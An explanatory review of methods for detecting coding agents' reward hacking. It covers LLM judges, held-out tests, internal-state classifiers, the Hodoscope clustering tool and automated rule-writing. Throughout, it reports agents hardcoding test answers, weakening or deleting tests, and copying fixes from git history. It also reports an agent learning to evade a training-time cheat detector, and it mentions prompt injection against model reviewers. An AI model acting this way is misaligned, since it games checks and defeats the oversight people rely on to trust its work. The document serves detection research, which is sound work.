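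Gabor and colleagues compared a language-model judge with two cheaper checks on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution file, a test script and a file of test cases, and could edit all of them. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

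In nine of the problems, classed as ambiguous, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table covers the other 145 problems, except that its figures for the held-out tests, four false alarms and three misses, are totals across the agents.

| Detector | What triggers it | False alarms | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit detector | Any change to the test files | Gemini deleting the test script after passing it | All answers written into the solution file |
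| Held-out tests | Passing the visible tests but failing a held-out one | Four honest attempts | Three heuristic solutions by Claude |
| GPT-5 judge | The model's own reading of the code | One | None |

The edit detector is a rule, and it worked as written. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script once its solution had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up after itself. Gabor and colleagues report five such deletions in one part of their paper and six in another, and the solution was correct each time. In a separate run, Gemini edited the script to remove its time limit. They class that as hacking, although the solution also passed the original script. In all the other confirmed hacks, the agent put expected answers into its solution, which the edit detector, by design, does not check.

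Held-out tests caught many of those hardcoded answers. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs but not in general, for example by always returning 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's other heuristic solutions passed the held-out tests too, because the problem's test cases covered its inputs poorly. Some of Claude's hardcoded solutions also failed the visible tests, so a team that screened only passing solutions would have missed them.

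The judge had the best results, but they rest on very few cases. Gabor and colleagues count 12 hacks in 308 runs of Codex and Claude Code, and their breakdown by problem type implies that only four were on unambiguous problems. If the GPT-5 judge caught all four, its true recall could still be as low as about 47% at 95% confidence. GPT-4.1 made no errors on the same problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks, apparently all of them.

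Recall is also uncertain because people reviewed only 27 cases, nearly all of which a detector had flagged. The researchers spot-checked some of the others and assumed the rest were honest. A cheat that all three detectors missed would therefore count as an honest solution.

On the ambiguous problems, the GPT-5 judge missed two hacks, both on a problem with a faulty test case. The agents had written code to satisfy the faulty test, but the judge did not receive the tests, so the code may have looked like an ordinary mistake. Adding the tests to the judge's prompt might fix this. Two false alarms concerned solutions that calculated the right answer and then looked up how many decimal places the tests required.

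Contest solutions are probably easier to judge than changes to a large codebase because they are short and have a clear purpose. Gabor and colleagues note that the model judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on SWE-bench tasks than on contest problems. They also cite METR's results for a judge on more complex tasks. That judge missed 16.7% of hacks, the same share as the GPT-5 judge across all EvilGenie problems, but its false-positive rate was 4.6% instead of 1%. If 1% of changes were hacks, about 15% of the changes flagged by METR's judge would be hacks, compared with about 46% for the GPT-5 judge.

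### Subtler cheats in longer records

Deshpande and colleagues tested model reviewers on full conversations between a user and a coding agent. Their January 2026 benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories, of which 249 contain no hack and the rest cover their 54 categories of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and to avoid obvious ones. Three software engineers then checked them and rejected about a fifth.

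The best reviewer, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one run at a time and 63% when it compared several in a group. The ordinary runs in a group probably help by showing the reviewer what normal work looks like. Scores rose further when a group contained more of them. A team that runs each task only once would have to pay for more runs or use runs from other tasks to get this benefit.

Deshpande and colleagues call this score the "detection rate", and in places they describe 63% as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 found. But they define it as a macro F1 score, the average of one F1 score for recognising hacks and another for recognising honest runs. Reviewers that catch very different shares of the hacks can all score 63%. With TRACE's mix of cases, a reviewer with no false alarms would score 63% if it caught only about 35% of the hacks, and 45% if it caught about 12%. A reviewer that flipped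 a coin would score about 50%.

The models were worse at catching hacks that depend on meaning than hacks with a recognisable form, while people did well on both. In one TRACE trajectory, for example, the agent raises a time limit instead of making slow code faster. That edit is often reasonable, and it is wrong here only because of what the user needed. Model reviewers are supposed to be better than rules at inferring purpose, so this weakness matters more than their overall score. The results don't show that rules would do better on such cases, and a rule would have even less to match.

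*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined TRACE with other public datasets to test whether a reviewer that does well on one source also does well on others. Six models read 5,021 cases from six sources, some single answers and some long trajectories. For each case, a model returned its reasoning and a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100.

The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest case, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every hack above every honest case gives 1. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962.

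AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, whatever the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision when hacks are rare. At a cut-off of 50, Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 93% of cases correctly and flagged 3.5% of the honest ones. If it also caught 90% of hacks, and 1% of changes were hacks, only about one in five flagged changes would be a hack.

Two of the six sources, TRACE and METR's MALT dataset, consist of multi-turn tool use. On these, the four strongest models that Quan and colleagues could test on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These two sources are the closest of the six to a coding agent's real work, so the pooled score probably overstates how well the models would review that work. But the sources also differ in their kinds of hack and in how people labelled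 them, so the length of the trajectories may not be the cause. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model overall, was more accurate on these two sources than on the others.

The RH-Detect results cast some doubt on TRACE's low scores. Qwen 3.5 Flash judged 80.2% of the MALT and TRACE cases correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have judged about 64% of the TRACE trajectories correctly, reading them one at a time. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's macro F1 of 45%, even though accuracy and macro F1 are different measures. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain much of the gap.

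Changing what a reviewer reads can affect its performance as much as changing the model. When Quan and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning from the transcripts, a small Qwen model's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while Qwen 3.5 Flash's fell from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of cases. When they had the weaker GPT-5 Nano pick out suspicious excerpts for the reviewer to read, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell to 0.879. A team that changes its reviewer's input therefore needs to measure the reviewer's performance again.

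Extra training did not reliably prepare a reviewer for unfamiliar data. The researchers trained the small Qwen model on five of the sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source. AUROC improved on five of the six, though on TRACE it rose only from 0.716 to 0.742. On School of Reward Hacks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Several of the datasets contain similar cheats, so the reviewer could do worse on a really new kind of misbehaviour than it did in these tests.

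### Reading the agent's internal states

While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal states, from the text so far. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise cheating from these numbers instead of from the finished text. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, solved contest problems in up to three attempts. It could edit the tests in some runs but only read them in others.

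GPT-5.4 labelled most of the dataset's 173,561 trajectories, and a fixed procedure labelled the rest. The best combination of classifiers, which also used features of the final files, reached an AUROC of 0.997 on problems outside the training data. Jiang and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each problem separately and then averaged the results, so a detector could not score well just by recognising problems where cheating was common.

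They also tested simpler detectors on the same trajectories:

| Detector | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Features of edits to the tests | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| The same, plus features for test values copied into the solution | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether the code takes a shortcut | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| HackTrace, combined version | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The detectors in the first two rows resemble rules because a person chose their features in advance, although a statistical method set the weights. The detector that looks only at edits to the tests was nearly perfect when agents cheated by editing tests, but did no better than guessing when the tests were read-only. By contrast, Qwen3-8B without extra training recognised hardcoded answers in the solution but often missed weakened tests.

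Here a model and a rule-like check each caught cases the other missed. But the second row shows that a simple program can also find most hardcoded answers once somebody thinks to compare the solution with the test values. The model's advantage was that nobody had to design those features first.

The HackTrace classifiers also worked when Jiang and colleagues changed the agent's instructions. The original prompt told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the read-only version said that recognising the example inputs was acceptable. After they removed these sentences from the read-only version, the agent cheated in only 37 of 4,000 runs. Without retraining, the classifiers caught 70% to 86% of these cases and flagged at most 0.3% of the honest runs.

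These tests cover new problems and new prompts, but not a new kind of cheat. The training data included all the main kinds in the test data: tampering with tests, hardcoding outputs, writing special cases and bypassing the evaluation. To measure transfer to an unseen kind, the researchers would have to leave one kind out of training and then test on it. The 0.997 is therefore only weak evidence of how well novel misbehaviour would be caught.

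In another experiment, they trained some detectors on labels that counted a cheat only if it succeeded, so failed attempts counted as honest. On problems with editable tests, most of these detectors ranked attempts to cheat as less suspicious than honest work, with AUROCs as low as 0.13. The detectors had learned the labels' definition of cheating, which excluded failed attempts. So a detector trained on labelled examples may have much the same limitation as a rule, because somebody first has to recognise the behaviour and label it.

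HackTrace takes little compute. The combined version runs in about 8 milliseconds and doesn't need a language model to reread anything. But HackTrace needs access to the agent's internal states, which a team usually can't get if it uses a commercial model through the provider's interface.

### Telling the reviewer which property to check

If rules miss new misbehaviour mainly because nobody has stated the property it violates, stating that property should help a model reviewer a lot. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests this on ordinary software faults. It defines logic bugs as conflicts between what software does and its invariants, the implicit rules for how it should work. One such invariant is that decompressing a compressed file should give back the original.

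Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports results for 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zstd. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the code from before each bug was fixed. It had to infer the invariant from the code in the blind trials, while the researchers stated it in the informed trials.

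| Method | Found blind | Found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to look for failures, and symbolic execution works out which inputs would send a program down a particular path. In this study, the model helped direct both tools. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input that gave different results before and after the official fix. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant, although an input could also succeed by luck.

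In code review, the model found nine more bugs in the same code when given the invariant. So in most of the cases it missed without the invariant, it could analyse the code well enough but had not worked out which property to check. This supports the view that missing specifications cause much of the difficulty in finding unforeseen faults.

Knowing the property itself probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because some of it may come from the invariant narrowing the reviewer's search of a large codebase. Stating the property also helped only the methods that could reason from it to an input that breaks it, and fuzzing still found just one bug.

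A rule's author has to turn a property into an exact test, whereas a model can start from a sentence in plain English. That makes a specification easier to use, but somebody or something still has to supply it, and a model can do part of that work too, as shown by the 11 bugs found blind. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties of Python code from the code and its documentation, then writes and runs tests for them. For example, if the documentation says that a function sorts a list, the agent could test whether the sorted list still contains all the original items.

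Newer models were much better at inferring invariants. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without any description of the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least 8 of the 10 disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most 1 of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so memory can't explain all of the improvement.

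Every program in this benchmark had a known bug, so the results don't show how often the reviewer would flag sound code. Logic bugs are also unintentional and visible in the code, unlike a fix copied from a later commit.

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* reports a similar pattern when models review their own code. In more than 3,000 trials, five models wrote code prone to ten known kinds of production failure, then reviewed it. They caught the serious failure 13% of the time, but always found it when asked about the situation in which it occurs. In one task, they wrote code that retries a failed request after one second, then two, then four. If a server goes down, all its clients may retry at the same moments and overload it again. The models almost always missed this in review, but explained it correctly when asked what would happen with 1,000 clients.

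This experiment comes from a personal blog, and its questions nearly named the fault, so the contrast is probably larger than a team would see in practice. A team could add such questions to its reviewer's prompt. Each would cover more cases than a rule, but the team would still be writing a list in advance, and a new kind of failure might not be on it.

### Where model reviewers fail

A model reviewer may give different verdicts on the same change. Lunghi and colleagues found that models can produce different outputs from run to run, even with a setting that should prevent this. A team that edits a rule can run the old and new versions on past changes and attribute every difference to the edit, but with a model reviewer, some differences may be random. A majority vote over several runs is more stable, but it costs several times as much and doesn't correct an error that the model makes every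 time.

Model review is also much more expensive than rules. Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Code Review, which sends several agents to examine each pull request, costs $15 to $25 per review on average. By comparison, the rule-like detectors in Jiang and colleagues' study each took about a millisecond on one processor thread.

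Anthropic says its engineers marked fewer than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. That suggests high precision for ordinary bugs, although some engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. The figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

The agent under review writes some of the text that the reviewer reads, so it may influence the verdict. If an agent adds a comment claiming that the specification requires its table of stored answers, a rule that searches the syntax tree will ignore the comment, but a model may believe it. The change could also contain instructions to the reviewer, an attack known as prompt injection. Gabor and colleagues point out that held-out tests are less vulnerable to this. Quan and colleagues note that model judges are also known to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own outputs. They leave it to later work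 to test against agents that try to evade detection.

An agent can learn to evade a detector without anyone intending it. Jiang and colleagues penalized their agent during training whenever a simple text classifier flagged possible cheating. By step 240, 339 of 344 shortcuts scored below the classifier's threshold, and most of them no longer contained telltale comments. The HackTrace classifier, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of them. If a team uses the same detector for training and review, the detector may therefore gradually stop working.

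Reviewers can also misjudge a problem's severity when it depends on facts outside the code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude Mythos Preview gave to 27 published vulnerabilities with later ratings by independent scorers and the software's maintainers. The ratings differed for 14, and the model had rated 13 of those too high. For example, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Such overestimates would push less urgent problems to the top of a review queue.

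A reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the change, especially if they are the same model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) checked the logs of 51 changes that a second model reviewed after Claude had approved them. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is weak evidence from one developer's own work, and Claude might have found some of those bugs on a second reading.

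Using a reviewer from another company may help, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models could share some blind spots. In the tests on planted vulnerabilities, judges from four companies each appear to have missed more than half of the vulnerable patches. The totals don't show whether they missed the same patches, which a team would need to know before relying on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

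## How is an unknown kind of misbehaviour found and made into a rule?

A team that cannot describe a kind of misbehaviour in advance can still look for unusual behaviour. Security researchers call this anomaly detection. In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed a system that builds a statistical profile of each user's normal activity on a computer and reports large departures from it. If an accountant who normally opens about 20 files a day opens 5,000 in one night, such a system raises an alarm even if nobody has written a rule about copying files. A team could profile coding agents in the same way and flag, for example, the only run in a thousand that contacts a particular address.

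But unusual behaviour is often harmless. Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed in *Outside the Closed World* that network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive research. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks machine learning does well. Lecture slides from UC Riverside list their reasons, including the high cost of errors, the enormous variety of normal traffic, and a "semantic gap" between a detector's results and what those results mean in practice. An agent that installs an unfamiliar debugging tool may be just as unusual as one that opens the grader's files, so we cannot identify which matters by measuring how unusual they are.

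Stanford lecture slides that cite the same paper suggest that, despite this problem, machine learning can identify informative features, which people then use to build detectors that don't use machine learning. An anomaly is then only a lead, and somebody still has to judge whether it is misbehaviour. After that, an ordinary rule can catch the same behaviour again.

### Comparing groups of agents

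*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such leads in agents' trajectories. The three researchers, two of whom also worked on ImpossibleBench, assume that misbehaviour is usually more common in some groups of runs than in others. One model may find a loophole that other models miss, or a model may cheat only on a benchmark that has a loophole. The tool therefore searches for actions that are common in one group and uncommon in the rest, and a person decides whether they are misbehaviour.

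A model reviewer may not be enough. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a `git log` command that an agent had used to retrieve the official fix for its bug, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after the researchers described the known exploit. This is a single example, and the first verdict was reasonable for a reviewer that saw only the command. But it is consistent with the larger experiment on logic bugs, in which Claude Mythos 5 found far more bugs once it was given the property to check.

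Hodoscope works in five steps:

1. It splits each trajectory into actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as a shell command, together with the output.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent purpose. The summary leaves out names that belong to a particular project. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of `django/apps/registry.py` becomes a note that the agent read some lines of a source file to inspect the surrounding logic.
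3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. Another program, t-SNE, uses these lists to place the actions on a flat map, where similar actions tend to lie close together.
4. For each group of runs, Hodoscope estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map.
5. It compares the densities and ranks the actions for a person to read.

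With K groups, the difference in density for group g at a point p on the map is:

```text
Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p), summed over every other group h
```

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at p. Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 in the part of the map where agents browse the Git history. For the first model, the difference is 0.30 − (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.27, so Hodoscope colours this region red on that model's map. If all three had a density of 0.30, the difference would be zero.

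Hodoscope first lists the action with the highest density difference. It then scores each remaining action by multiplying a weight based on its density difference by its distance to the nearest action already listed. Hodoscope uses distance because a ranking by density alone would fill the top of the list with near-copies of one action. Actions in ordinary regions keep a small weight, so some of them eventually appear too.

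### The history left in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which most of a software library's code is removed and an agent has to write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and found that a cluster of version-history commands stood out for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark still included the project's earlier commits. The agent looked through them, found the original code and copied it.

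The researchers told the maintainers, who removed the history and measured the scores again. Five models did worse:

| Model | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 also took 1,404 seconds after the repair instead of 376, as one would expect if it now had to write the code. The evidence for the other models is weaker. Every score in the table is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark has 16 tasks. A drop of 12.5 points would then mean only two more failed tasks, and a model's score could vary that much between runs.

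The loophole was new to Commit0, but this kind of cheating was already known. SWE-bench users had reported in 2025 that agents were copying fixes from the Git history, so a team with a rule for `git log` could have flagged the same runs. Hodoscope's contribution was to find them without that rule.

### How much reading does the ranking save?

Zhong and colleagues measured the saving by counting how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. They used Commit0 and two data sets with known problems. In the first, they compared GPT-5's work on ImpossibleBench's contradictory tasks with its work on the original tasks. In the second, they compared iQuest-Coder-V1, which had worked on SWE-bench with future fixes left in the repository history, with four other models.

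| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving actions in the group | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| First case, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| First case, Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| First case, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| First case, without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |

The positions are averages over ten repetitions. Hodoscope reached the first case within about four actions on all three data sets and reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23. The reduction was largest on ImpossibleBench, where misbehaving actions were rarest. They made up 1.1% of actions there, so a reader who picks actions at random needs about 91 attempts (1 / 0.011) to find one.

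Comparing groups is the method's central idea, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two data sets, reading the densest parts of the target group's own map worked almost as well. Even on ImpossibleBench, the average result without a comparison (62) is only a rough guide, because results varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of 72).

A standard outlier-detection method did worse than Hodoscope in every test, even though the researchers tuned it with the correct answers. On SWE-bench, a reviewer using it had to read 87 actions to reach the first case of misbehaviour, three times as many as when reading at random. An outlier detector ranks any odd action highly, while Hodoscope favours behaviour that one group repeats. This supports Sommer and Paxson's doubts about treating anything unusual as suspicious.

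The figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Zhong and colleagues counted positions only within the group that they knew had misbehaved. Someone who did not suspect any particular model would have to read the top few actions for all 15 models on Commit0, perhaps 60 in total, which is still not much. The count also stops at the first misbehaving action, even if a reader would not recognise it as misbehaviour. On ImpossibleBench, only about 1 of the first 20 actions was an edit to a test file, the only form of cheating that counted towards the score. Some of the others may have been different kinds of cheating.

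The 6-to-23-fold saving applies only to behaviour that a rule can describe, because the researchers needed a text pattern for each kind of misbehaviour to score the ranking automatically. The evidence for subtler behaviour is less formal. By browsing the map, the researchers found special-case code and hidden counters on ImpossibleBench after reading no more than 12 actions in under ten minutes, but they knew the benchmark well.

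Processing 11,855 actions with this method cost about $35, and replacing the language models with weaker ones from 2024 hardly changed the results.

### What a comparison between groups can miss

Hodoscope needs at least two well-chosen groups, because the densities cancel out if every group misbehaves equally often. For example, so many agents inside OpenAI used a shared message board that comparing agents within the same evaluation might have revealed little. A comparison with runs from before May, when the notes began, would have had a better chance.

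Rare behaviour is also hard to find this way. If an agent deletes a production database once in 20,000 actions, the deletion adds a single point to the map and forms no cluster, though a team would care more about it than about a thousand lookups in the Git history. Command filters and sandboxes suit such actions better because they don't depend on repetition.

Summarising the actions may also hide some differences. The summaries leave out file names and the content of outputs so that similar actions end up together. An agent that reads an old commit to understand a regression could therefore get nearly the same summary as one that reads a later commit to copy the fix. A reader can open the original command from the map to check, but the ranking may not separate the two.

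Hodoscope also relies on the trajectory, which may not include what a script did after the agent started it. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the system calls (requests to the operating system) and network traffic of every process that an agent starts. It summarises each run by its commands, files and network hosts, and compares the summaries. It could tell runs of different tasks apart in 92.2% of comparisons. Among runs that passed all their tests, it found activity unrelated to the task in 18% and reads of the grading files in 7%. The test results alone would not have revealed either, although unrelated activity may be harmless.

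Developers who train their own models can also look for unexpected behaviour in the training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) represents changes in a model's behaviour and individual training examples as lists of numbers, measures how similar they are, and groups the results for people to review. Nobody has to specify a behaviour beforehand. The groups included changes in formatting, longer answers and contaminated training examples. This method can point to the cause of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, but it requires the training data, and the paper's prompts came from ordinary chat users, not coding tasks.

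### Provoking new failures from old ones

Testers can put an agent in situations that resemble past failures instead of waiting for it to misbehave. In *ABTest*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) collected 400 reports of failures in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, prioritising those that developers had confirmed. In one report, a user asked Gemini CLI to move files into a new folder, and the agent later apologised for losing them.

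Dai and colleagues broke these reports into 47 workflows, such as "run a command, observe the failure, repair it and run again", and 128 types of action, such as writing a result without overwriting an existing file. Pairing each workflow with each type of action gives 6,016 combinations. A language model kept the 647 that formed a coherent task in which failure would leave evidence. Another step turned each of these into concrete instructions for Click, a real Python project.

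One of these tasks told the agent to create two files, undo part of the work by deleting one, and check that the other remained. The agent deleted the right file but then ran the tests again, which recreated it. It also tried to edit an unrelated test file. Combining the original workflow and action could reveal this problem even if neither had failed in quite this way before.

The team ran all 647 tasks with five combinations of agent and model. Automatic checks raised 1,573 flags, and two of the researchers examined each one. They confirmed 642 (40.8%), and the share confirmed ranged from 23.1% to 59.9% across the five combinations. Of the confirmed cases, 134 were critical, 140 concerned a missing or incomplete result, and 368 were minor. A task that failed with two models counts twice in these totals.

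Many of the 642 cases are honest failures by this reference's definition, and most of the models were small or old. The researchers call the cases new because nobody had reported them before, which is a weaker claim than finding new kinds of misbehaviour. Recombining known failures can reveal problems that occur only when two circumstances coincide, but it is unlikely to produce something like an agents' message board unless a past report contains at least one element of it.

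### Searching transcripts with a broad description

A team can also describe a problem broadly enough to cover ways it could happen that nobody has listed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* tested this with scanners, language models that each read a transcript and look for one type of flaw. One scanner looked for any case where an agent had access to the answer without doing the intended work.

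The scanner worked on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. In one task, the agent was supposed to run three scripts and report the label of an orange line in the final plot. Instead, it read the label in the plotting code without running the scripts. The researchers believe that nobody had reported this weakness before. The scanner detected the problem without needing a prompt that mentioned plotting code.

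But broad descriptions produced many errors. With GPT-5.4, the scanner for leaked answers caught 70% of the cases that people confirmed but flagged 16% of the acceptable transcripts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught 42% and flagged 5%. Flagging a transcript when either model did caught only 75% of the confirmed cases and flagged 20% of the acceptable transcripts. The scanners flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, because those tasks involve looking for hidden information. The people who checked the results could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them.

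The same study calculates how many clean transcripts a team needs before it can rule out a common flaw. Suppose a flaw occurs in 5% of transcripts and a scanner catches half of the cases. Each transcript then has a 2.5% chance of producing a correct flag, and the chance of seeing none in 120 transcripts is 0.975^120, or about 5%. So 120 transcripts without a flag are fairly good evidence that the flaw occurs in less than 5% of transcripts. But the calculation depends on the scanner's recall, the share of cases it catches. If the scanner cannot recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour, its recall for that kind is zero, and no number of clean transcripts would rule it out.

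### Estimating how much remains unseen

A team that sorts its confirmed incidents by kind can estimate how often the next one will be of a kind it has never seen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses only the kinds that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen once / total number of incidents

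If a team has 200 confirmed incidents and 14 of them are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 14 / 200, or 7%. This works because an incident picked at random from the 200 has a 7% chance of being one of those 14, and only those are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199. The next incident should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same source as the others.

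Even under ideal conditions, a count as small as 14 leaves a margin of error from roughly 3% to 11%. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts cases into kinds. If the team counts a Git lookup and a download of the same fix as two kinds, more kinds will have only one case, and the estimate will rise.

The bigger problem is that a team can count only the incidents it detected, so an estimate of 7% is strictly the chance that the next confirmed incident is of an unseen kind. Suppose, with invented detection rates, that the team's checks catch 90% of misbehaviour of familiar kinds but only 10% of misbehaviour of unseen kinds. If 1,000 incidents include 596 of familiar kinds and 404 of unseen kinds, the checks would catch about 536 and 40 of them respectively. Unseen kinds would then make up 7% of confirmed incidents but about 40% of all incidents. The estimate can therefore be far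 too low when the checks are bad at catching new kinds of misbehaviour.

Good-Turing also assumes that incidents arrive independently and that their source stays the same. Neither assumption is likely to hold for coding agents. One loophole in a popular benchmark can produce hundreds of identical incidents. If 1,200 agents used one message board and the team counted each agent separately, the total would rise from 200 to 1,400 and the estimate would fall to 1%. The team would still have learned almost nothing about other kinds of misbehaviour. Counting the episode as one incident would avoid this problem.

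Old incidents may be a poor guide to how a new model behaves. Zhong and colleagues mention that METR saw much more sophisticated reward hacks from OpenAI's o3 onwards than from earlier models. An estimate based on the earlier models' incidents could not have allowed for that change. A team could restart the count with each model, but it would then have few incidents to count. The estimate is probably most useful as a warning, because a high value shows that the current list is incomplete, but a low one doesn't rule that out.

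### Turning a discovery into a rule

Once someone has recognised a new kind of misbehaviour, someone has to write a rule broad enough to catch the next case. Researchers have automated parts of this work for ordinary software faults, where a repair shows both the faulty code and the correct version.

*TyPatch* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026) used language models to turn old repairs in the Linux kernel into typestate rules, each of which follows one object through a few named states. For example, a kernel function that reserves memory may fail and return a null pointer, which does not point to any memory. The rule marks the returned pointer as "maybe null". If the code checks the pointer and finds it isn't null, the state changes to "not null". If the code uses the pointer while it is still "maybe null", the rule reports a bug.

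The language model writes only the states and the actions that change them. A shared analyser, which people wrote once, follows the object through assignments, function calls and branches. This division matters because a model can identify what is missing from faulty code and still fail to write a program that detects it. An earlier system, KNighter, had the model write the whole checking program. For one repair, all 20 programs it generated compiled, and all 20 plans behind them correctly identified the missing check, but only two of the programs could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code.

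Wang and colleagues gave 100 past repairs to three language models, which together produced 249 rules. Some repairs yielded no rule. The model could return "NoRule" when a repair did not fit the format, for example because it depended on a numerical limit. The rules found 559 distinct bugs in a recent version of Linux, of which kernel developers have so far confirmed 121. In one case, a rule derived from a repair to the code for fast network transfers found the same mistake in a driver for mobile connections.

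Precision was only about 8%, so reviewers faced 10 to 12 false reports for every real bug. The researchers compared each rule with the repair it came from and judged that 236 of the 249 rules preserved the repair's central idea. The other 13 found only one real bug among 340 findings, but dropping them would have raised precision only from 8.0% to 8.2%. Most false alarms therefore came from rules that described their original bug correctly. Since a rule that fits one known bug may not work on other code, a team has to test it there too.

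*Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes SESAA, a system that starts without any past repairs. One language model writes search queries for the analyser Joern, and a second model, the critic, reviews the results. The critic opens a "ticket" for each apparent false alarm and each suspected missed vulnerability. The first model then changes its queries or writes a rebuttal.

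In a typical repair, an early query might flag any database command that receives text from a web user. This is dangerous if the program pastes the text into the command itself, but safe if it passes the text separately as a value. The improved query checks for user text only in the command itself. The finished queries are ordinary code, so people can read and run them without either model.

SESAA never had access to the correct answers. On a benchmark of 1,230 small Python test cases, its queries reached an average F1 of 0.742 over eight runs. CodeQL scored 0.30 with its standard security rules and 0.70 after another language model had tuned them with the correct answers. The gap between 0.742 and 0.70 is within the variation between runs, so SESAA roughly matched the best tuned tool.

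It is less clear whether the critic was responsible for this. Without the critic, the average F1 was 0.713, and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing either type of ticket had no significant effect either, but with only five runs per comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The first model eliminated 665 findings in response to the tickets. Of these, 568 were false alarms, but 97 were real vulnerabilities. Automatically rewriting rules to reduce false alarms can therefore remove correct detections without anybody noticing, unless a team keeps confirmed cases and checks every new version against them.

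In a small pilot study, Melo and colleagues had the model write queries for real projects before a vulnerability entered the code. The queries later flagged 10 of 19 vulnerabilities. This shows that a rule can sometimes be written before the first example appears, but the queries targeted familiar types such as path traversal and code injection. On the benchmark, too, the system was told which 14 categories counted towards its score. Both SESAA and TyPatch are better evidence that models can write rules for known kinds of fault than that models can discover new kinds.

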